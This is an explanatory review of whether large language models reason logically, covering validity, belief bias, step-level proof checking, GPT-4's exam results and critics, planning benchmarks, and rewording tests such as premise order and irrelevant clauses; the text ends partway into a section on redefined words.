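# Can large language models reason logically, and does practical use depend on it?

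## What would count as logical reasoning in a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people have disputed whether these models also draw conclusions that follow from the information they receive, or only write text that resembles the work of people who do. The answer matters less when companies use LLMs to draft letters, which mostly takes good prose, than when they use them to decide whether an insurance policy covers a claim, where a wrong inference costs money. The disagreement is partly over facts about the models and partly over the word "reasoning", which some people apply to anything that reliably reaches right conclusions and others reserve for a particular kind of process.

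### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program running the network picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. No separate program in this basic loop checks the reply against the facts or the rules of logic.

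The probabilities come first from pretraining. The developers feed the network passages from web pages, books, articles and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next in each passage becomes more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The penalty depends only on how probable the network made the text that was actually written, so truth and validity matter only as far as they make a text more probable. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that better texts do not remove the problem, because good textbooks print mistaken solutions in order to explain the mistakes. They found such passages in the pretraining data of OLMo, an open family of models. To predict those passages well, a network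 has to predict the errors in them.

A second stage, post-training, does take correctness into account. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people preferred one over the other. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and almost nobody outside research uses one directly.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. A reasoning model is an LLM trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more probable), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first widely known one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024.

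### Kinds of inference

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of the field, adopts a broad definition of reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. Logicians divide reasoning into three kinds. Deduction draws conclusions that follow necessarily from the premises. If all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper conducts electricity. Induction goes from cases to a general rule, as when someone finds that fifty copper wires all conduct and concludes that copper wires do in general. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain an observation. If a lamp is dark while the rest of the house has light, the bulb has probably failed. Inductive and abductive conclusions are at best probable, and new information can overturn them. Most of the argument about LLMs concerns deduction, because it has an exact standard of correctness.

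The standard for logical reasoning is validity. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally as the conclusion holding under every interpretation of the symbols that makes all the premises true. A single counterexample, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, therefore proves an argument invalid. A valid argument can still have false premises, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk," where the first premise is false. A sound inference is a valid one with true premises. A model can reach a false conclusion by starting from a false premise or by taking an invalid step, and looking up the facts corrects only the first kind of error. Papers on LLMs often use "sound" more loosely, for any step without a visible flaw.

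### A believable argument that fails

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. One of those that Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give as examples runs: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. All three statements are true. Asked whether the argument is valid, a model might write the following:

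> Yes, the argument is valid. By the first premise, flowers need water, and by the second, roses share this defining need. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The answer reads well, but it is wrong. It relies on the word "defining", which no premise supports, because things other than flowers may need water too. An argument of the same form about a different subject shows the error: all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid, and the argument about roses is invalid for the same reason. Its premises establish only that flowers and roses both belong to the set of things that need water, not that roses are flowers.

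People also fall for such arguments, because a plausible conclusion makes the argument for it look valid. Psychologists call this belief bias. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models for it on 160 syllogisms. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave the right verdict in 82.0% of trials where logic and common belief agreed and in 35.2% where they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100.0% and 99.2%. So by 2025 the best models no longer fell for the rose argument, though weaker ones still did.

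### Three tests of increasing strength

Researchers have in effect used three increasingly strict tests of whether a model reasons or just produces a lucky or familiar answer.

- **The answer test:** the final answer is right.
- **The step test:** every written step is valid, up to and including the step to the final answer.
- **The generality test:** the model applies the same rule correctly whatever the wording or the size of the problem.

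The answer test is easy to run, but a model can pass it by accident, since guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. Zheng and colleagues show how a model can pass it and fail the step test. They had ten models solve logic puzzles, translated each written step into formal logic, and gave the result to a theorem prover, a program that checks mechanically whether one statement follows from others. In one puzzle, the model had to judge the statement that Fiona is not big. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly derived that Anne is big, then made an invalid step from that to a verdict about Fiona, which happened to be right. The weak point of the method is the translation. It worked almost without loss on artificial puzzles but failed on about 32% of the cases in a collection that people had written in everyday English.

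The gap between finding the right answer and reasoning soundly was much larger on harder problems. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 new inequality problems written by olympiad medallists. A model had to find, for instance, the largest constant for which an inequality always holds. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both the right answer and no flawed steps. For o1 the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. The most common flaws were gaps in the argument and generalising from a few examples, such as claiming that an inequality holds for all positive numbers because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. Other LLMs marked the solutions, so the scores are open to some doubt, though the LLMs' marks agreed closely with human marks on a trial set. Training may help explain the gap, because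 reinforcement learning often rewards a correct final answer whether or not the argument is complete.

The gap has narrowed a great deal since then. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform that tests each new model on fresh mathematics. An earlier version of *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs. One of MathArena's current tests asks models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. Weaker systems also still produce fluent but faulty proofs on research-level problems. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight failed proofs and attributes every failure to what it calls premise smuggling,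 where the error is concentrated in a few unjustified claims on which the rest of the proof depends.

Some researchers consider whether a model used the intended method, as well as whether its steps are valid. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted how often models reached a correct answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying out numbers, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to require. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers to hard science and mathematics problems, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of the older GPT-4.1's. The panel of LLMs used to detect shortcuts agreed with human experts about three times in four, and it missed shortcuts more often than it reported false ones.

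However, the figures are not rates of invalid reasoning. In the paper's leading example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The reasoning was therefore valid, although it skipped the number theory that the problem was supposed to exercise.

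The generality test covers more than one of a model's solutions. One part of it, the rewording test, poses the same logical problem in different words or in a different order. Poddar and colleagues wrote each of their 40 basic syllogisms in four versions: the original, one with nonsense terms such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Kimi-K2 gave the right verdict in 96.0% of trials, but it gave the same verdict on all four versions for only 88.3% of the syllogisms. Since the four versions share one logical form, some of its verdicts must have depended on something other than that form. However, consistency alone is weak evidence of logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on 75.0% of the syllogisms, largely because it called nearly all of them invalid.

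The other part of the test is whether a model still reasons correctly as problems get larger. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to fill gaps in proofs. The ten best models became less accurate as the gaps grew longer and as they had more rules to choose from. People also fail this test if it is applied strictly, since belief bias makes their answers depend on wording and they make mistakes in long calculations without paper. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a model's competence extends than whether the model passes.

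### Results or process

People who judge by results consider the three tests sufficient. In their view, a system reasons if it keeps drawing valid conclusions on problems it has never seen, however they are worded, and its internal workings don't matter. Others think reasoning depends on how the system reaches its conclusions. Mondorf and Plank call reasoning "a fundamentally process-oriented activity" and distinguish a model's reasoning performance (its scores) from its reasoning behaviour (how it arrives at them). Their survey concluded that the models of the time relied on surface patterns in their training data. It covers nothing later than the first half of 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

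The sceptics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", is older still. It comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, an LLM that gives a valid conclusion is reproducing patterns from valid conclusions that people wrote.

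Chan and colleagues make this idea more precise and limit it to base models. They start from the machine learning rule that a system should be measured on what it was trained to do. If a program that sorts tumours into benign and malignant can also guess the patient's sex, that ability is incidental, and its mistakes about sex are little evidence about programs built to identify sex. They argue that logic is similarly incidental to base models, which learn to produce linguistically plausible text and reach valid conclusions as a by-product.

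Chan and colleagues demonstrate how a model can reach a valid conclusion without any logic. From the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", it follows that Sam made dinner. A model can produce this conclusion with two mechanisms that researchers had already found inside such networks. One outputs the name that has not yet been repeated, and the other copies the words that followed that name before. If the second premise is changed to "Sam made dinner", the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam may also make dinner when Ann has not had lunch. Chan and colleagues built 7,600 pairs of prompts on this pattern and ran them through 13 base models. Most of the models completed the valid and invalid arguments in the same way nearly every time. The few exceptions had not detected the fallacy either, but mostly garbled the expected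 sentence, for instance by changing its tense.

Even if all this is true, a by-product of training may be a real ability. Evolution never rewarded people for valid syllogisms as such, yet some people are good at them. Pretraining also favours logic to some extent, because working out what follows is a good way to predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof. On this view, the test is whether the resulting mechanism distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. The lunch-and-dinner mechanism does not, so the experiment is good evidence against logical ability in those models on that pattern, but it does not show that every mechanism produced by pretraining has the same failing.

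Chan and colleagues report two findings that favour the reply. Base models' scores on reasoning tests often predict how well the models do after post-training, and with the right steering base models can write long chains of thought that end in correct answers. They respond that post-training may improve scores by teaching a model to attempt the question at all, and that nobody has cleanly separated this effect from a gain in reasoning. But if post-training mainly teaches a model to attempt the question, much of the ability to answer it must come from pretraining, which also supports the reply.

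A model's internal activity can also explain its test results. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that the patterns of internal activity that go with the verdicts "valid" and "true" are similar in Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the pattern for "true" to a model's activity could flip its verdict on whether an argument was valid. Such a model does well as long as valid arguments have believable conclusions. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion, but only 60.9% of those with a false one. When it wrote out its steps first, it recognised 93.1% of the valid syllogisms with false conclusions.

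## How well did GPT-4 reason?

In 2023 GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on several professional exams but failed logic puzzles that involved five blocks or seven cards. Studies of this contrast over the next two years mostly agree that GPT-4 and the models of its time usually got a single step of inference right but went wrong when a problem needed many steps combined correctly. Later models have done much better on these multi-step problems.

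### Exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's results on exams written for people with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Each percentile is the estimated share of human candidates who scored lower.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (licence to practise law in the US) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th |
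| LSAT (admission to US law schools) | 149, about 40th | 163, about 88th |
| GRE Quantitative (admission to graduate schools) | 147 of 170, about 25th | 163 of 170, about 80th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150, 10th to 19th | 30 of 150, 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 260, below 5th | rating 392, below 5th |

The LSAT comes closest to a test of deduction, because many of its questions require the candidate to work out what follows from a short passage. GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10, which is what a candidate could expect from guessing every answer, since the test has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer. Contest problems in mathematics and programming rarely hint at the method, so the candidate has to find the steps unaided. Newer models have long since passed this level. GPT-5.5 came close to a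 perfect score on the USA Math Olympiad, for which the AMC contests are the first qualifying round.

Some of the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI reran each exam without the questions it had found there and reported the lower of the two scores. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, objected that the search looked only for three random 50-character strings from each question, so it would miss a reworded copy. OpenAI also found that the base model did as well on the multiple-choice questions, on average, as the post-trained one. That is consistent with the view that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, though these exams may test knowledge as much as reasoning.

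The bar exam result became the most famous and most disputed of these scores. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, gave GPT-4 the July 2022 exam and scored it at 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that even Arizona, which has a high pass mark, requires only 273. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) first questioned the percentile rather than the total. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, but the 90th percentile matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, which is taken mostly by people who failed in July. On the July chart, the same score falls at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then estimated the scores of first-time test takers, using official averages and assuming a bell curve, and put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.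 Among those who passed, it placed at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, which make up half of the exam.

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half and got the same score as the original test, but doubted the grading of the essays. The original researchers reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. GPT-4 probably passed either way, since its essay score would have to drop by more than 25 points out of 200 before it failed in Arizona. Martínez's figure for people who passed is more relevant for comparing GPT-4 with working lawyers. All the percentiles are weak evidence about reasoning, because people sit the exam without books and GPT-4 had effectively absorbed the books in training. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, recommends treating all such scores as rough estimates, since they shift with the wording,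 the tools available and the scoring method.

### Sparks of intelligence, or no reasoning at all

Before GPT-4 was released, a group at Microsoft led by Sébastien Bubeck tested it on tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They made up many of the tasks so that the answers could not be in the training data. One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on them. The group's paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, but also reported that it was bad at planning ahead.

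Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist at the medical AI company Dyania Health, used much the same method and came to the opposite conclusion. He had defended LLMs in January 2023, writing that they were more than stochastic parrots. In August he published 21 short problems, most of them new and the rest altered to make them harder to recognise, with GPT-4's replies in full. GPT-4 solved none of them, and Arkoudas called it "utterly incapable of reasoning".

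In one problem, five blocks stand in a stack. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is there a green block directly on top of a block that isn't green? There must be, whatever the color of the third block. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which isn't green. If the third block isn't green, the green second block sits on it.

GPT-4 answered that the premises did not settle the conclusion that a green block sat on a non-green one. It had tried two ways of colouring the other three blocks. In one, it found a green block on a non-green one. In the other, every block except the fourth was green, and GPT-4 wrote that no green block sat on a non-green one, although the third sat on the fourth. When Arkoudas pointed this out, GPT-4 declared the conclusion proved. That was a worse mistake than the first, because it had checked only two of the eight possible colourings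 and a proof has to cover them all. Arkoudas also complains that GPT-4 should have called the conclusion disproved if it believed its counterexample. That seems unfair, because the premises do not settle a conclusion that holds in one arrangement and fails in another.

Another problem is a version of the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Seven cards have a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other. The visible faces are 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. The task is to decide which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a multiple of 4 on one side is yellow on the other. Only a multiple of 4 paired with a colour other than yellow can break the rule, so the answer is 16, red and green.

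GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30. It explained that 50 and 30 needed checking because a yellow patch behind them would disprove the rule "that only multiples of 4 can have yellow on the other side". But the word "only" is not in the rule, and GPT-4 had treated "if" as "if and only if". It applied this reading inconsistently, leaving out 23 because, it said, the colour behind a number that isn't a multiple of 4 doesn't matter. It also skipped red and green, which could have exposed a violation.

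Arkoudas expected to be accused of cherry-picking his 21 problems, and replied that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car will not care that the other three are fine. This reply works against one of the two claims he wanted to refute, that GPT-4 could serve as a ready-made component in medicine, science or engineering, because a handful of repeatable failures on easy problems is reason enough to hold back. He also wanted to refute the claim that GPT-4 reasons about as well as an average person, but the failures are weak evidence against that without people's results on the same problems. In the well-known Wason task, for example, most people choose the wrong cards.

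Arkoudas replies that people make careless slips and correct them, whereas GPT-4 repeated its errors under questioning. His best evidence is a problem where GPT-4 was given a set of eleven even numbers and had to count the subsets that add up to 37. There are none, because even numbers never add up to an odd number. GPT-4 answered that there were four and listed subsets containing 9, 21, 27 and 35, which were not in the set. Several times, it apologised and then produced new lists containing 1, which was not in the set either. On other problems, however, it accepted a correction at once and repaired its argument.

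The 21 problems also don't show how often GPT-4 reasons incorrectly. Arkoudas says that its answers could vary from run to run and that the errors tended to persist, but he does not report how often. He also writes that if a person made such mistakes, he would attribute any amount of flawless reasoning elsewhere to memorisation or cheating. That standard can't distinguish a system that reasons unreliably from one that never reasons, because it dismisses every success. A reader commenting on *LLMs can't reason?*, a sympathetic post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected that the paper had hardly considered prompting methods that were known to help, such as sampling many answers and taking the most common. The Microsoft paper also relies on hand-picked examples, so the same doubts apply to its evidence that GPT-4 can reason.

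Arkoudas's problems have been public since August 2023, so a correct answer from a newer model might come from its training data. The closest thing to a retest is by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In 2023, he and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on a set of handmade mathematics and science problems. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same set to an early version of o1. It did much better than GPT-4 but still fell well short of a perfect score, and many of its errors were on problems about space and shape. Davis warned that these answers, too, had been online for a year. Arkoudas later built ProofGrid, a benchmark of proofs.

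### Valid steps in the wrong direction

To find out why a model fails, researchers need problems they can vary one feature at a time. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such a set, PrOntoQA, and used it to test GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which came before GPT-4. A program generates a small hierarchy of three to ten categories, describes it in simple sentences and asks whether a statement is true or false. Every proof uses only modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" that Fae is a carnivore. Because the sentences are regular, another program can translate the model's chain of thought back into logic and check each step.

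In one example, the premises include that cats are carnivores, that no carnivore is herbivorous, that carnivores are mammals, and that mammals are vertebrates and warm-blooded. Fae is a cat, and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two steps, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous. After the first step, a model could also validly conclude that Fae is a mammal. Saparov and He call such a step misleading because it is valid but leads away from the goal. A model that takes it can continue validly to "vertebrate" and "animal" without ever determining whether Fae is herbivorous.

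The models were good at producing valid single steps, even in invented hierarchies where no memorised fact could help. But when several valid steps were available, they sometimes took the wrong one and did not go back to try the others. This happened often enough to be a main cause of wrong answers, and giving the models examples of how to search and back out of dead ends did not solve the problem. They were much less likely to make this mistake when the hierarchy matched the real world, so what they had learned about animals in training was probably helping them choose. This supports the sceptics, because only the premises should matter in a deduction. However, the share of right answers tracked the share of valid proofs fairly well when Saparov and He allowed proofs to skip obvious intermediate steps.

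Developers have since worked directly on this weakness. Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought in which they can drop one line of argument and start another, and accuracy on PrOntoQA rose between 2023 and 2025.

### What happens as problems grow

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 on three tasks that a short procedure can solve at any size. The tasks were multiplying whole numbers, solving the logic grid puzzle often credited to Einstein (in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet), and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. For each problem, they drew a graph of the intermediate results, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. The length of the longest path through the graph measures the same thing as proof depth, the number of inference steps from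 the given facts to the conclusion.

GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and fell to nearly zero as they grew. Part of such a decline can be explained by larger problems having more steps, each with a small chance of error. For example, if a multiplication takes 25 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that the whole calculation is right is 0.98 to the power of 25, or about 0.60, which is close to GPT-4's score. With 100 steps, it is about 0.13.

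Dziri and colleagues believed the problem was worse than accumulating slips. They tested this by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, none larger than three digits by three or four by two. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions with every step written out gave the same result. Training far beyond the point where scores levelled off, in one run that cost $50,000, did not help either. A person who has learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, if slowly. GPT-3 seemed instead to have learned to recognise pieces of calculations from its training and join them together.

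The errors fit this account. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digits depend mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both ends right without doing the multiplication. In an example from Arkoudas's paper, GPT-4 gave 1,996,025 for 1405 times 1421. The correct answer is 1,996,505, so only two digits in the middle were wrong.

Dziri and colleagues argued from these results that LLMs of this type "could be inherently limited" on problems that combine many steps. Their training experiments all used GPT-3, which was already an old model, and no reasoning models existed yet. The clearest evidence on whether the limit was inherent has come from planning problems.

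### Planning

A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and asks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Planning is a good test of long deduction because each action has conditions that earlier actions must satisfy, and a program can check the finished plan exactly. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University turned such problems into a benchmark called PlanBench. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they reported that GPT-4's plans worked only about 12% of the time on average. GPT-4 failed almost completely when they gave the blocks and actions unrelated names, which leaves the logic unchanged.

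Kambhampati continued to find faults in the first reasoning models. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical essay in Communications of the ACM about a 2025 Apple paper, credits him as perhaps the first to show that o1 had the weakness Apple documented, which was unreliable reasoning on problems unlike those in the training data.

That assessment is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. For comparison, they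 ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, the closest relative of GPT-4 in the list, does not write a long chain of thought before it answers, while the three models below it do. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to its training on problems that require reasoning. One of GPT-5's plans was valid through all 1,729 steps. A plan that long would almost never succeed if each step had an independent 2% risk of error, so the earlier models' limits were not inherent to systems that predict the next token.

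Memory might still explain part of the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names. For instance, it identified Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure of the moves. It recognised puzzles in only four of the eight domains. Yet with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, which suggests that recognition didn't help it much. The conventional planner remained clearly ahead in some domains. It solved 31 of the 45 problems about planning the movements of planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. It also ran on a single processor and typically finished within seconds.

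On PlanBench itself, models from late 2025 onwards do well but unevenly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four sets of tasks without help, while GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between the sets. GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the sets when used within a system that states the problem in a formal planning language, but did much worse without that system.

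Newer tests still show a gap between getting parts of an answer right and getting all of it right. *PlanningBench* (2026) scores each answer for both partial and full correctness. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model, which has since been superseded, scored 92 on the partial measure and 63 on the full one at its highest effort setting. The gap usually arose because parts of the plan were inconsistent with one another, rather than because the model misunderstood the task.

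## Do the models follow the logic or the wording?

The main method for telling inference from imitation is the rewording test. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the logical form of the premises, so researchers can keep the form, change the words and see whether the answer changes. One such test renames the blocks in a planning problem, which made GPT-4 fail but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro.

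If a model's answers to two versions of a problem with the same logic differ more often than its answers to one version asked twice, something other than the logic must be affecting them. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model follows the logic, because it may have made the same mistake twice or used a shortcut that works on both versions. The two versions also have to be equally hard, and some of the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024 did not quite meet that condition.

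### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of those same parents, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. To see whether training caused this, they trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Afterwards GPT-3 could give the name from the description in 96.7% of cases, but the description from the name in only 0.1%.

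The reversal curse is weak evidence about deduction, because the same models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. It affects what a model can recall from training, so it matters more for questions answered from memory than for questions about a document the user supplies. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by training a model on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*).

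The order of premises should not matter to a deduction either. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models facts about Alice and rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked them to prove a conclusion such as "Alice is wozz". They accepted an answer only if the whole proof was valid. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules were in the order the proof uses them, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in four other orders. Its most common mistake was to invent a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to apply rules in the order they read them, and when the next rule doesn't apply yet, they sometimes make up the facts it needs. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 94.1% to 85.0%, when the sentences were reordered. That drop probably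 overstates the usual effect, because Chen and colleagues searched for orders that made a model fail.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum of 15 and 14 is 30 rather than 29. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It understood the instruction, since it could usually say which number comes next in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity is a more likely cause than difficulty, because base 9 lies between bases 8 and 10. But GPT-4 was not just reciting, because guessing would rarely produce a correct two-digit sum, and its base-9 score rose to 88.4% with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both recite and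 reason to some extent.

How common the answer is as a piece of text also affects accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words, although the procedure is the same. The size of the shift also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13 places, which is far more common online than 12. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Pretraining rewards a model for finding probable text, and in these cases GPT-4 gave a probable sentence instead of the correct one.

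In the most widely cited of these experiments, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five and answered 185. The added clauses reduced accuracy by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and significantly even for o1-preview. Including eight worked solutions to the same question, without the extra clause, in the prompt did not generally prevent the drop.

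Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for the view that LLMs match patterns and do not reason formally. A milder explanation is that school problems seldom contain useless information, so the models had learned to use everything they were given. That would still be a failure of reasoning, but a more specific one. Their other test, which changed only names and numbers, had a smaller effect. Most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the variants, probably because some had seen the originals in training. For GPT-4o, the best model of its kind at the time, the difference was negligible.

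### Believable conclusions

Belief bias makes people accept the argument about roses, and it can also make them reject a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared models with people on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another, judging syllogisms, and choosing cards in the Wason task. Both models and people were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logical answer.

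GPT-4 had a milder form of the same weakness. It judged 98.8% of 81 arguments correctly when the premises agreed with common sense, and 82.7% after Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues reported that 12 of the 14 models they tested did better on syllogisms where logic and belief agreed than on those where they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points over all 14 models but was under two points for the four most accurate ones.

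The average is a poor measure of belief bias, however, because the two groups also differ in how many of their syllogisms are invalid. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the agreeing group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the conflicting group. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap, called nearly everything invalid, so its gap may have little to do with belief. The two models with a gap in the opposite direction, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Qwen3, tended to accept arguments, which also fits this explanation.

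Comparing each model's verdicts on the same syllogism with ordinary words and with nonsense words is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 19.0% of the syllogisms and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 0.8%. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing valid arguments with one another, and still found a large gap when Qwen2.5-32B answered without a chain of thought. So weaker models and models that answer without a chain of thought do show belief bias, even if the average is a poor measure of its size.

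### Definitions that models ignore

A prompt can also give a familiar word a new meaning, as contracts often do when they define "employee" to include contractors. A model that reasons from the premises has to use the new meaning, even though the old one was far more common in its training data.

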